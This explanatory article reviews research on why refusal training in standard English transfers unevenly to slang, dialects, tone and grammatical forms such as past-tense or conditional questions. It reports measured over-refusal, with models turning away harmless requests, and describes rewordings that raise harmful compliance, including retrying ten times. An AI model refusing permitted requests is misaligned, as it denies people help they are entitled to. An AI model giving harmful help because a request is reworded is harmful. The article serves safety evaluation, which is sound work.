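# Why refusal training in standard English carries over unevenly to other registers and dialects

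## Refusal training, registers and dialects

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. People write to chat assistants in many kinds of English, including careful prose, slang, technical shorthand and the dialect they grew up with. A model that declines a harmful request in one of these should decline the same request in the others, but researchers who reword a fixed set of requests find that it often does not.

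### How developers make a chat model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. In pretraining, developers train the network on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web, adjusting its numerical weights to improve its predictions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, pretrained on as many as 5.9 trillion tokens. Text on that scale includes slang, dialect, legal drafting and forum arguments. After pretraining, the model can continue a text, but it has no settled habit of answering or refusing users' questions.

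Models learn those habits in post-training. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, describes the usual recipe, which combines supervised tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning.

In supervised tuning, developers collect prompts with exemplary answers and train the network to reproduce the answers. That amounts to minimising

$$L = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, q)$$

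where $q$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the answer's token at position $t$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to that token after the prompt and the answer so far. For a harmful prompt the exemplary answer is a refusal. Notice that the formula has no term for harm. Training makes a refusal more probable after prompts like the ones in the data, and nothing in the formula settles whether "like" means similar in purpose or similar in wording.

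Preference optimisation trains a model on comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers to the same prompt, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their rankings, and the chat model is then trained on the reward model's scores for its answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model. Each of its training examples contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and the update favours the preferred answer while limiting how far the model drifts from a fixed reference copy (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). The preferred answer would be a refusal for a harmful prompt and a helpful reply for a harmless prompt that looks dangerous.

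Reinforcement learning now goes well beyond human preferences, since a program can often check an answer directly, for example by running code against its tests. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon recipe with one round of supervised tuning followed by seven more stages, for reasoning, coding, instruction following, three kinds of tool use and, last, the quality of open-ended answers.

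Post-training has used little computation compared with pretraining. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early chat-style model from 2022, Türkoğlu gives 4.9 units of computation for supervised tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning, against 3,640 for pretraining the underlying GPT-3. Post-training therefore used less than 2% as much computation as pretraining. Its share has probably grown since, though the best open figure is rough. Ettinger and colleagues spent about 47 days pretraining their larger model and about nine on post-training, including repeated runs to find good settings.

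Safety data, which pair harmful requests with refusals or near-harmful requests with proper answers, are a small part of post-training. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without a long chain of reasoning, the three safety sets hold 110,295 of the 2,152,112 prompts for supervised tuning (about 5%) and 26,671 of the 259,922 for preference optimisation (about 10%). Its reinforcement learning stage uses general chat, mathematics and code. Chang and colleagues list six categories for their nine million supervised examples, and safety is not one of them, although the general chat data may include some refusals. Apart from safety data, these mixes consist of instruction data, meaning ordinary requests with ordinary answers. Most open safety data are in English. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, call the existing sets heavily English-centric in language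 and culture.

### Dialect, register, tone and grammatical form

A dialect is the variety of a language that a regional or social group speaks, with its own systematic grammar and vocabulary. Standard English is itself a dialect. In *Standard English*, the sociolinguist Trudgill estimates that about 12 to 15% of the British population speak it natively, most of them near the top of the social scale. It differs from other dialects in that dictionaries and grammar books have fixed its forms, schools teach it, and publishers print it. Studies of dialects in the United States call the American version Standard American English.

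Other dialects of English have their own rules and are not standard English with mistakes. The one that matters most to American research on language models is African American English (AAE), which papers also call AAVE or AAL. Pullum's *Attacks On Ebonics Overlook The Facts Of Language* (1997) sets out some of its rules. Speakers use "be" for habitual action, so "they be sayin'" means that they say it regularly, and they never drop this "be". Elsewhere they can drop "is" and "are", as in "he good", but only when the verb is in the present tense, unstressed, not negated and not at the end of a phrase. Russian and Hungarian have a very similar rule. AAE can also mark a negative more than once, as in "Ain't nobody called", which is ordinary grammar in Italian. The Linguistic Society of America's *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997) called the variety "systematic and rule-governed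 like all natural speech varieties" and rejected the labels "slang" and "broken English".

Slang belongs to register, the variety of language a speaker chooses for a situation, rather than to dialect. Pullum describes it as a finite list of vivid, informal words and phrases, and by no means all speakers of African American English (AAE) use it. Trudgill reserves "register" for the vocabulary of a topic or activity, such as law or pigeon fancying, and uses "style" for degrees of formality. Many writers use "register" for both, and the wider use suits research on refusal, where slang and technical jargon both test whether refusal training in standard English carries over.

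Trudgill's main point, that dialect and register vary independently, holds despite the change of label. A speaker of standard English who says "bloody knackered" is still speaking standard English. "There was two eskers what we saw in them U-shaped valleys" combines non-standard grammar with the technical vocabulary of physical geography.

Tone and grammatical form are distinct from register and dialect. Tone is the attitude or feeling that a wording conveys, such as politeness, anger or panic. Grammatical form covers mood (whether the sentence is a command, a question or a conditional), tense, and voice (active or passive). *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) varies all three in its experiments on refusal.

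| Wording | What differs from the plain version |
|---|---|
| My bread usually burns on the bottom. Explain how to prevent it. | Nothing: standard English, neutral, a command |
| My loaves always get torched underneath. Gimme the fix. | Register: informal, with slang |
| My bread be burning on the bottom. Explain how to prevent it. | Dialect: the habitual "be" of AAE |
| My bread usually burns on the bottom and I'm at my wits' end. Please, please explain how to prevent it. | Tone: distressed and pleading |
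| My bread usually burns on the bottom. How can I prevent it? | Grammatical form: a question |

All five are versions of the same request. The AAE version contains no slang or errors. A careless reader would miss that "my bread be burning" means this happens regularly, whereas "my bread burning" would mean it is happening now. A misspelling, unlike a dialect form, is a departure from what the writer meant to write, though some test sets list the two together as types of rewording.

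Surface form is the way a request is worded, apart from what it asks for. A surface cue is any feature of that wording that a model uses in deciding whether to refuse. In real messages these features tend to vary together, since people who write to a chatbot in dialect are often writing informally as well. An experimenter who rewrites requests in slang can easily change the tone and sentence type too, and then can't tell which change affected refusals. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tries to separate these features. It starts with 440 unsafe instructions, all written as commands, and rewords the whole set in 20 separate ways, including as questions, in slang and with misspellings.

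### The style gap

Researchers compare wordings using two rates. The harmful compliance rate, which papers often call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that the model answers. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it declines.

Studies differ in what they count as compliance. Xie and colleagues classify replies by the help they give, so a reply that apologises and then gives substantial help counts as compliance, and one that opens with "Sure" but gives no help counts as a refusal. Klerings and colleagues count a reply only if a language model rates it as both compliant and harmful. They checked these ratings by labelling 120 replies by hand and found ten disagreements. In nine of them, the model had recorded a refusal where the human saw compliance, so the reported rates are, if anything, slightly low.

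The number of attempts matters even more. Klerings and colleagues ask each question ten times and count a success if any reply is harmful. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the ten-attempt rate would be $1 - 0.95^{10}$, about 40%. For Google's small Gemma-2 model with two billion weights, the largest increase they found from a change of grammar was 60 percentage points with ten attempts and 24 with a single, deterministic answer. One study's ten-attempt rate therefore can't be compared directly with another's single-attempt rate.

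Measuring over-refusal requires harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because models rarely refuse requests that are plainly harmless. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open post-training recipe, uses XSTest, a test set with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that share their vocabulary. Neuwinger and colleagues go further and build matched pairs. They take a harmful request and replace the few words that make it harmful with harmless ones, keeping the rest of the wording the same. Human experts agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones, so some of the refusals that the pairs count as excessive may have been reasonable.

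Even so, their results show why the rate of answering harmful requests and the rate of refusing harmless ones are each nearly useless alone. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, answered none of the 200 original English requests in their main harmful set and 0.4% of the translated ones, but it also refused 31.8% of the matched harmless requests.

The style gap is the difference that wording makes to either rate. For a set of requests in standard English and the same set in another wording,

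$$G_{\text{harmful}} = C_{\text{other}} - C_{\text{standard}}, \qquad G_{\text{harmless}} = R_{\text{other}} - R_{\text{standard}}$$

where $C$ is the harmful compliance rate and $R$ the over-refusal rate. A positive $G_{\text{harmful}}$ means that the other wording obtains more harmful answers. A positive $G_{\text{harmless}}$ means that people who write that way get turned away more often for no good reason. The counts below are invented, with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in each row.

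| Wording | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | $G_{\text{harmful}}$ | $G_{\text{harmless}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 10 | 10 | | |
| Other wording, more compliance | 22 | 4 | +12 points | −6 points |
| Other wording, more over-refusal | 4 | 22 | −6 points | +12 points |
| Other wording, both | 22 | 22 | +12 points | +12 points |

In a simplified picture, the model scores each request for apparent danger and refuses those that score above a cut-off. Raising the cut-off produces the "more compliance" row, and lowering it produces the "more over-refusal" row. In either kind of threshold shift, the model still separates harmful from harmless requests about as well as it does in standard English, but it refuses fewer or more requests overall. Moving the cut-off cannot produce the "both" row, where the scores of harmful and harmless requests must overlap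 more than they do in standard English.

Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use for tasks of this kind, puts a number on the separation:

$$d' = z(\text{share of harmful refused}) - z(\text{share of harmless refused})$$

Here $z$ converts a share into a distance in standard deviations on the normal curve. For the invented counts, $d'$ is about 2.6 in standard English, 2.5 for "more compliance", 2.5 for "more over-refusal", and 1.5 for "both". A study that tests only harmful requests would find the same 12-point gap for "more compliance" and for "both". A developer could fix the first by moving a threshold but would have to teach the model something new to fix the second.

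### Candidate explanations

Researchers have proposed several reasons why refusal might follow wording, and more than one may hold for the same model.

- The safety data may be too narrow, so that the model has hardly ever practised refusing a request in slang, in dialect or in an unusual sentence form.
- Refusal may depend on surface cues, so that the model declines when a request is harmful and also has the wording typical of the harmful training examples.
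- Instruction data may turn some styles into cues to comply, because the model has seen many ordinary requests in those styles and a helpful answer to every one.
- The model may understand the wording poorly and miss what the request is for, which is how *TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, accounts for failures that remain in newer models.
- The model may represent internally that the request is harmful while the signal that produces a refusal stays too weak to do so.

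## How much refusal changes with slang and sentence form

By the end of 2024 researchers had good evidence that refusal depends on how a request is worded. Xie and colleagues tested eight models on the SORRY-Bench variants. Rewriting the requests in technical terms raised harmful compliance in all eight, by 8 to 19 percentage points, while slang raised it by 12 points in OpenAI's GPT-4o and lowered it by 11 in a model from Mistral. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) reworded 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. GPT-4o answered 1% of the original requests. When given 20 past-tense rewordings of each, it answered at least one for 88% of the requests.

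### Slang in more recent models

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, reran all 20 variants on more recent models. They tested three commercial systems, six small open models, and four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on and off. Each model gave one answer per request. SORRY-Bench's judge, a small language model that Xie and colleagues trained on human labels, classified each answer by whether it gave real help.

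OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 17.0% of the 440 original requests and 26.1% of the slang versions, a difference of about 40 requests. No other variant had a higher rate. But its average over all 20 variants was 13.4%, lower than its rate on the original plain commands. Someone who saw only the original rate and the average would conclude that rewording makes GPT-5.5 slightly safer.

The table gives harmful compliance in percent, with the number of variants in each group in the column heading.

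| Model | Original | Writing style (6) | Persuasion (5) | Cipher (4) | Translation (5) | Mean of 20 | Highest variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.0 | 19.3 | 17.0 | 4.7 | 9.8 | 13.4 | 26.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.2 | 19.9 | 45.1 | 0.8 | 9.1 | 19.7 | 57.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.2 | 23.6 | 47.9 | 0.8 | 7.1 | 21.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.1 | 24.1 | 82.8 | 1.4 | 18.3 | 32.8 | 91.5 |
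| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.6 | 39.0 | 88.0 | 1.8 | 41.3 | 44.4 | 94.4 |

GPT-5.5's average is low because nine of the 20 variants are ciphers or translations, and it complied with few of those. Its average over the other eleven, all in readable English, is 18.3%, a little above the base rate.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale within the writing-style group, which covers questions, slang, uncommon dialects, technical terms, role play and misspellings. GPT-5.5's mean for the group is only about two points above its base rate. Without slang, the other five styles average 17.9%, so slang accounts for most of the rise. A developer who tracked only the group mean would see almost no change, even though slang drew about 1.5 times as many harmful answers as plain commands did.

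For the other four models in the table, the highest figure comes from a persuasion variant, in which the message also gives the model a reason to help. These variants change the message's content as well as its style, so they are weak evidence about register. On the writing variants alone, the figures for the two Claude models barely changed. Those for the small open models changed more, and Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 11 points on average.

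The low cipher figures are not evidence of good refusal, because the scoring procedure expects a reply in the same code as the request. Latif and colleagues decode every reply before judging it, so if a model fails to understand the cipher or answers in plain English, the decoder turns the reply into gibberish and the judge records no compliance. In the 2024 results, Mistral's model complied with 67% of the plain requests and with none in one of the ciphers, presumably because of this decoding step and not because it was better at refusing coded requests. Translated replies go through a small translation model, which sees only the first 3,000 characters. Slang scores can also be affected, though less severely, because a model that misreads a slang request and answers a harmless question instead counts as having refused. This would make the measured gap too small.

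The nine-point slang gap is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain. With 440 requests, nine points is about three standard errors, and two runs of one Olmo 3 model on the original requests, with identical settings, differed by only half a point. But the gap is the largest of 20 results, and chance tends to inflate the largest of many noisy results.

The rate of unsafe help is much less certain than the gap between styles. Latif and colleagues also used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge replies to the original requests. It rated 3.4% of GPT-5.5's replies as unsafe help, compared with the 17.0% reported by SORRY-Bench's judge. In the Haiku count, GPT-5.5 had returned nothing for 54 of the 440 requests and the provider had blocked another 37, and Latif and colleagues scored all 91 as safe. They capped GPT-5.5's replies at 1,024 tokens, which a reasoning model can use up before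 it starts to answer, so the cap may explain some of the blanks. If blank replies are more common in one style than in another, they will widen or narrow the measured gap for reasons unrelated to refusal training. The past-tense result also varied by judge. The 88% for GPT-4o came from a GPT-4 judge, while Llama-3 70B gave 65% and a keyword rule gave 73%. A comparison between styles is therefore meaningful only when the same judge has scored both wordings.

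Tone also affects refusal. In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) found that rewriting harmful requests in emotional tones raised compliance across 16 models, in some cases by more than 50 points.

Every request in SORRY-Bench is unsafe, so we can't tell from the 26.1% whether slang made GPT-5.5 worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or just more likely to answer any request.

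### Eight grammatical forms in 16 models

Klerings and colleagues did include harmless requests. They started from JBB-Behaviors, the public test set that Andriushchenko and Flammarion had used for their harmful requests. It has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on related topics, all written as commands. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, then rewrote each request in seven other grammatical forms. It sometimes refused to rephrase a harmful request, so the researchers gave it five chances and wrote any missing versions by hand.

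The forms are the original command, a statement, a conditional, a nominalised version (with a noun in place of the verb, as in "the repair of a bicycle"), a passive question, and active questions in the present, past and future tense.

The 16 models come from eight open families, with a smaller and a larger model from each, and range from seven to 70 billion weights. For each model, Klerings and colleagues compared the command form with whichever other form produced the most harmful answers. Compliance was higher with the other form in all 16 models, by between 15 points (Tulu-3 70B) and 71 points (Apertus 8B).

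Picking the worst of seven forms can exaggerate the effect by chance, as can picking the worst of 20 variants. To account for this, Klerings and colleagues resampled the requests 10,000 times, choosing the worst form again each time, and the rise held up for every model. More convincingly, the conditional was the worst form for all 16 models. If the differences between forms were due to chance, the worst form would have varied from model to model.

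Larger models were not reliably better. In three of the eight families (Gemma-2, Gemma-3 and DeepSeek), the bigger model had the bigger rise. But the set includes no commercial systems, and GPT-5.5's modest gains on the writing variants are a reason not to assume its rise would be close to 71 points.

The design also helps to explain the past-tense result. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared direct requests with past-tense questions, so the sentence type and the tense may both have changed. Their future-tense questions worked less well than past-tense ones but still raised the success rate on GPT-4o from 1% to 61%, which suggested that tense was only part of the cause. Klerings and colleagues tested questions in all three tenses, so they can separate the two effects. In their single-answer counts, Gemma-2 2B, the smallest model they studied and an addition to the main 16, answered none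 of the 100 harmful commands, 11 of the present-tense questions and 17 of the past-tense ones. About two thirds of the increase came from the change to a question, and the rest came from the past tense.

This conflicts with the 2024 results from SORRY-Bench, where six of the eight models answered fewer unsafe requests when Xie and colleagues phrased them as questions. The falls were large only in Vicuna, Mistral and OpenChat, and Mistral and OpenChat already answered about two thirds of the original requests. In the other five models the change was two points or less in either direction. The difference in content between the two test sets may explain some of the conflict. SORRY-Bench includes topics such as legal advice that most models answer freely, and rephrasing a request as a question can't remove a refusal if the model would have answered anyway. But nobody seems to have run the two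 sets on the same models with the same judge, so the direction of the question effect remains open for requests in general.

Klerings and colleagues gave three models 60 everyday requests phrased as commands, and the models refused at most 1% of them. The same models refused between 10% and 35% of the near-harmful commands. Any effect of grammar on refusal seems limited to requests that already look somewhat dangerous.

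### What "at least one of ten tries" does to the numbers

The rises of 15 and 71 points are in the ten-attempt rate, which widens gaps between low per-try rates. A 2% chance of a harmful answer per try becomes an 18% chance of at least one over ten tries, and a 10% chance becomes 65%. A style that moves a model from 2% to 10% per try therefore raises its ten-attempt rate by 47 points. Gaps between high per-try rates shrink instead. A model that moves from 40% to 50% per try goes from 99.4% to 99.9% over ten. Because the size of the rise depends heavily on the model's starting rate, one can't rank the 16 models by it with much confidence.

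This arithmetic assumes that every request has the same chance of being answered, but real requests differ. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, GPT-4o answered 57% of the past-tense questions on a single try. If every request had a 57% chance on each try, five tries would have gotten answers to nearly 99% of them, but 20 rewordings got answers to only 88%. GPT-4o apparently answered some requests almost at once and kept refusing others through repeated past-tense rewordings.

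Gemma-2 2B's rises, 60 points over ten tries and 24 on one deterministic answer, point the same way. If every request had been equally likely to succeed and the command had started at zero, a per-try gap of only nine points would have been enough to produce the 60. The deterministic measurement is well above that, which again fits a model that answers a subset of the requests readily. (A deterministic answer is not quite the same as one sampled try, because the model takes the likeliest token at each step. It can refuse every time a request that it would answer in, say, a third of random samples.)

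The ten-try rate is the realistic one for misuse, because a determined attacker can try ten times. Someone who happens to write in the conditional or in slang sends the message once, so the single-try gap matters for them. Most of the alarming numbers in this literature apply to the attacker's case.

### Threshold shift or lost sensitivity

Klerings and colleagues published the number of requests that Gemma-2 2B refused in each form, for harmful and near-harmful requests alike. The counts agree with the single-answer figures, and they make it possible to separate a threshold shift from a real loss of sensitivity. The separation measure $d'$ from signal detection theory has a companion, the criterion, which describes where the cut-off sits:

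$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

Here $H$ and $F$ are the shares of harmful and harmless requests that the model refuses. At $c = 0$ the cut-off is midway between the two groups of requests. The model is biased toward refusing when $c$ is negative and toward answering when $c$ is positive.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) applies these two measures to refusals. Because a rate of exactly 100% has no finite $z$, it adds half a refusal to each count and one request to each total. We calculated the last two columns below by applying its formulas to the Gemma-2 2B counts, and these values do not appear in either paper.

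| Form of the request | Harmful refused (of 100) | Near-harmful refused (of 100) | $d'$ (our calculation) | $c$ (our calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 100 | 25 | 3.2 | −0.96 |
| Statement | 98 | 30 | 2.5 | −0.72 |
| Passive question | 90 | 8 | 2.6 | 0.06 |
| Present-tense question | 89 | 16 | 2.2 | −0.11 |
| Future-tense question | 88 | 16 | 2.1 | −0.09 |
| Past-tense question | 83 | 17 | 1.9 | 0.00 |
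| Nominalised | 79 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.16 |
| Conditional | 76 | 8 | 2.1 | 0.34 |

For the passive question, the corrected rates are 89.6% and 8.4%. Their $z$ values are 1.26 and −1.38, so $d'$ is $1.26 + 1.38 = 2.64$ and $c$ is $-\tfrac{1}{2}(1.26 - 1.38) = 0.06$.

Gemma-2 2B refused 98 harmful statements and 90 harmful passive questions. It also refused 30 near-harmful statements but only 8 near-harmful passive questions. The model separated harmful from near-harmful requests almost equally well in both forms (2.5 for statements, 2.6 for passive questions), while its criterion for refusing moved by about 0.8, so the difference is close to a pure threshold shift. The drop in harmful refusals would look like a safety failure on its own, but the model also turned away legitimate requests about a quarter as often in the passive form.

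The model refused 8 near-harmful requests phrased as conditionals, the same number as in the passive question, so by that measure it is equally willing to answer both forms. But it refused only 76 of the harmful conditionals, 14 fewer than in the passive. A shift in the refusal cut-off can't explain this, because a cut-off that let through more harmful requests would also have let through more harmless ones.

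Refusals of harmful requests drop from 100 for the command to 76 for the conditional. A threshold shift accounts for roughly 3 of those 24 points, and lost sensitivity accounts for the other 21. One way to estimate this split is to keep the model's sensitivity at its level for commands and relax the cut-off until it refuses only 8% of the near-harmful requests. On these figures, it would still refuse about 97% of the harmful ones.

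That split is shaky because the sensitivity for commands was calculated from a perfect score. A model that refused 100 harmful requests out of 100 might have a true refusal rate of 97%. Starting from 97%, the relaxed cut-off would give 88%, so the shift would account for about 9 of the 21 points between 97 and 76. The threshold shift therefore probably explains between a tenth and two fifths of the worst gap, and lost sensitivity explains the rest.

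The small differences in the table deserve little weight. With 100 requests in each cell, the standard error of $d'$ is between 0.2 and 0.3 for most forms and about 0.5 for the command, which is too large to tell whether $d'$ is lower for past-tense questions than for present-tense ones. The criterion is estimated about twice as precisely and varies by more than a point among the seven reworded forms, so the threshold shifts among them are better supported than the differences in sensitivity.

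Klerings and colleagues count only harmful replies as compliance, so a vague, useless reply to a harmful request phrased as a conditional appears in their table as a refusal. The near-harmful requests are meant to look dangerous, so a model that hesitates over some of them is not necessarily making a mistake. A lower $d'$ describes the model's refusals and not its internal states. In the researchers' probes of those states, harm recognition changes little with grammar.

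For comparison, Gupta and Tanwisuth varied the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to a model, across 13 models while keeping the users' requests fixed. Instructions to prioritise refusing gave an average criterion of 0.30, and instructions to prioritise answering gave 0.55. Sensitivity changed much less consistently between prompts. The models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but they tested each of the three commercial models on only 28 to 30 requests, so there is little evidence about current frontier systems. In Gemma-2 2B, grammar alone moved the criterion by 1.3. This is a rough comparison because the models and requests differ, but changing the sentence form shifted this small model's readiness to refuse about five times as much as changing the system prompt shifted the average model's.

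## What is known about English dialects

Klerings and colleagues could tell a threshold shift from lost sensitivity because they gave the same models the same harmful and near-harmful requests in eight grammatical forms. Nobody seems to have run that experiment for English dialects. The closest thing is one of the 20 SORRY-Bench variants, which rewrites the unsafe requests in uncommon dialects. In tests by Latif and colleagues, GPT-5.5's average rate across the five writing styles other than slang, which include dialect, was less than a point above its rate on the original commands. That gives no sign of a large dialect effect, but the average could hide one.

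The other studies of dialect measure related outcomes, such as filter scores or exam accuracy, rather than refusal itself, so each needs some interpretation before its results can be applied to refusal training.

### A reported "dialect jailbreak"

Haq and Saldías (2026) make the strongest claim in *Dialect vs Demographics*, reporting that dialect acts as a "dialect jailbreak", "reducing refusal probability to near zero". A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its refusal training should prevent. Their data do not support the claim for African American English (AAE) and contain no harmful requests.

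Haq and Saldías took 2,219 sentence openings, such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of", from BOLD, a set of Wikipedia extracts for measuring social bias. They asked two open models, Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B, to write a one-sentence response to each opening, and they worded the instruction in six ways. Three versions were in standard English with a short biography of the user, a male sales executive who was White, Black or Singaporean. The other three had no biography, with one each in standard English (as a control), AAE, and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, which blends in Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. The Wikipedia text stayed in standard English throughout.

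The topics were sensitive (gender, race, religion and politics), but completing a sentence about a topic such as anarchism harms nobody, so every refusal in this study is an over-refusal. Haq and Saldías leave it to future work to test whether the effect extends to malicious requests.

Qwen never refused, so the refusal results come from Gemma alone. Haq and Saldías found Gemma's refusals by searching its replies for 13 phrases. Some of these, like "I cannot", suggest that the model is declining, while others, like "provide the full prompt", suggest a request for more information. They call the second kind soft refusals and count them because the user still doesn't get the sentence. Of Gemma's 1,743 refusals, 1,705 were soft and 38 were firm. Asking for the rest is a fairly sensible reply to half a sentence and has no obvious connection to safety.

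The counts below are out of 2,201 openings in each condition.

| Instruction | Soft refusals | Firm refusals | All refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English, no biography | 95 | 5 | 4.5% |
| AAE, no biography | 116 | 3 | 5.4% |
| Singlish, no biography | 16 | 2 | 0.8% |
| Standard English, White biography | 440 | 15 | 20.7% |
| Standard English, Black biography | 630 | 7 | 28.9% |
| Standard English, Singaporean biography | 408 | 6 | 18.8% |

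The first three rows show the effect of dialect. Gemma refused 0.9 points more often after the AAE instruction than after the standard English one. This difference is about 1.3 standard errors if we treat the two rows as independent samples, so AAE made little or no difference. Singlish lowered the refusal rate by far more than chance would explain. In the notation of the style gap, $G_{\text{harmless}}$ is about +1 point for AAE and −4 points for Singlish.

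The large effect in the table comes from the biographies. Adding the White biography to the instruction raised the number of soft refusals from 95 to 440, and changing "White" to "Black" raised it to 630. This is a good reason to worry about assistants that store facts about their users, but it isn't evidence about dialect, because all three biographies are in standard English.

The "near zero" claim depends on how Haq and Saldías grouped the conditions. They classed the standard English control with the two dialects as "implicit" and compared that group with the three biographies. Their headline figure, a 99.88% fall in the odds of refusal, therefore largely measures the effect of leaving out the biography. They also attribute a fall of about 98% to implicit dialect, but this figure comes from a regression with the White user as its reference group. It compares the control with the White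 biography, and neither prompt is in dialect. In the same regression, the refusal probability for AAE is 0.6 points higher than the control's.

Haq and Saldías anticipate the objection that the fragments confused Gemma. They point out that the fragments were identical in every condition, and that for 706 of them Gemma complied under some instructions and refused under others. This shows that the wording of the instruction affected how often Gemma asked for more text, but not that a safety mechanism was responsible. Only 38 of the 13,206 replies were firm refusals, so the data contain hardly any safety behaviour to explain.

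The Singlish result is also limited because Haq and Saldías wrote only one instruction per dialect and reused it for every opening. The 2,201 replies therefore give a precise estimate of how Gemma reacts to one Singlish sentence, but a very poor estimate of how it reacts to Singlish in general. The Singlish instruction says "answer" where the control says "response", and small differences like this might well affect whether a model asks for the missing half of a text. A fair test would need dozens of instructions per dialect, by different writers.

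The keyword search worked well. Two reviewers checked 504 replies and found that it had flagged no compliant replies as refusals, but had missed two or three refusals among the 336 replies it didn't flag. At that rate, it would have missed about 16 refusals in the Singlish condition, where it found 18. The control's count would rise by a similar number, so the Singlish count would still be well below it.

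Haq and Saldías also conclude that dialect speakers receive "less sanitized" answers. They used an automatic classifier that estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how negatively a text portrays its subject. Relative to the control, replies were 0.006 more negative after the AAE instruction and 0.016 more negative after the Singlish one. The sample is large enough that these shifts may be real, but a reader would struggle to notice them.

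There is little other evidence on chat models. In a small informal test, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was asked a short list of open-ended questions in standard English and in AAE, ten times each. Another model scored how well the answers matched human values, and the scores were nearly identical in the two dialects. But most of the questions weren't harmful requests, the test didn't measure refusal, and a chatbot had written the AAE versions. Outside English, harmful compliance was only 0 to 8% when harmful requests were simply translated into varieties of Chinese.

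### Text filters for image generators

Better-controlled evidence exists for the separate filters that many AI products run on the user's text. These filters are classifiers that score the text for harm and flag it if the score passes a cut-off. Their errors can show how a safety system reacts to dialect when nothing else changes, but not how a chat model learned to refuse, because the filters have not gone through refusal training and don't write replies.

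In August 2026, Kim, Choi and Kim audited three filters for harmful prompts in *Not Safe for All*: NSFW-T, an open classifier; LatentGuard, which measures how close a prompt is to a list of harmful concepts; and OpenAI's commercial Moderation API. They collected 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless image-generator prompts in standard English, and used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to rewrite each one in African American English, Chicano English, Singlish, Indian English and Jamaican English. This gave 23,080 pairs of standard and dialect prompts.

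Of the three filters, NSFW-T flagged many more harmless prompts in some dialects, LatentGuard flagged more harmful ones, and the Moderation API flagged fewer harmful ones. The table gives detailed results for NSFW-T. Its last two columns contain the separation measure $d'$ and the criterion $c$, calculated from the published rates by treating a flag as a refusal. A lower $c$ means that the filter flags more readily.

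| Variety | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | $d'$ (our calculation) | $c$ (our calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 71.6% | 15.6% | 1.6 | 0.22 |
| AAE | 88.1% | 32.4% | 1.6 | −0.36 |
| Chicano English | 76.1% | 43.8% | 0.9 | −0.28 |
| Singlish | 74.1% | 21.3% | 1.4 | 0.08 |
| Indian English | 69.4% | 15.7% | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Jamaican English | 73.2% | 8.0% | 2.0 | 0.39 |

NSFW-T separates harmful from harmless prompts as well in AAE as in standard English, but its threshold for flagging is effectively lower, so it flags harmless AAE prompts twice as often. In Chicano English, the filter loses nearly half of its ability to separate the two kinds of prompt. In Jamaican English, it does better than in standard English. Each rate is based on more than 2,000 prompts, so these differences are well outside sampling error.

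LatentGuard shows the same pattern for AAE, with $d'$ staying at about 1.5 while $c$ falls from 1.05 to 0.67. It catches 52% of harmful AAE prompts but only 37% of harmful standard English ones, and it also flags more harmless prompts in AAE (8.1%, up from 3.8%). Kim and colleagues describe LatentGuard as over-flagging toxic prompts, which is odd because catching more of them is an improvement.

The Moderation API caught 30.0% of the harmful prompts in standard English, 26.9% in AAE and 25.4% in Jamaican English. It flagged almost no harmless prompts in any variety. Kim and colleagues also tested it on German and Arabic, where its detection rate was 7.7 percentage points lower in Bavarian than in standard German and 2.5 points lower in Egyptian Arabic than in Modern Standard Arabic.

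The most useful part of the audit is a control for unfamiliarity. A filter might react to dialect only because it has seen little text like it, in which case any unusual text should have the same effect. To test this, Kim and colleagues put random typos into each standard English prompt and adjusted their number until the prompt had moved as far from the original as the dialect version had. They measured distance with CLIP, a network that turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. The effect specific to the dialect is then

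$$\text{bias gap} = \Delta_{\text{dialect}} - \Delta_{\text{typo}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the change in the share of prompts flagged, relative to standard English.

Typos changed NSFW-T's flagging rate on harmless prompts by less than half a percentage point, while AAE raised it by 16.8 points and Chicano English by 28.2, so unfamiliarity can't account for the difference. NSFW-T flagged fewer harmful prompts when they contained typos and more when they were in AAE, so the bias gap for AAE is 20.2 points.

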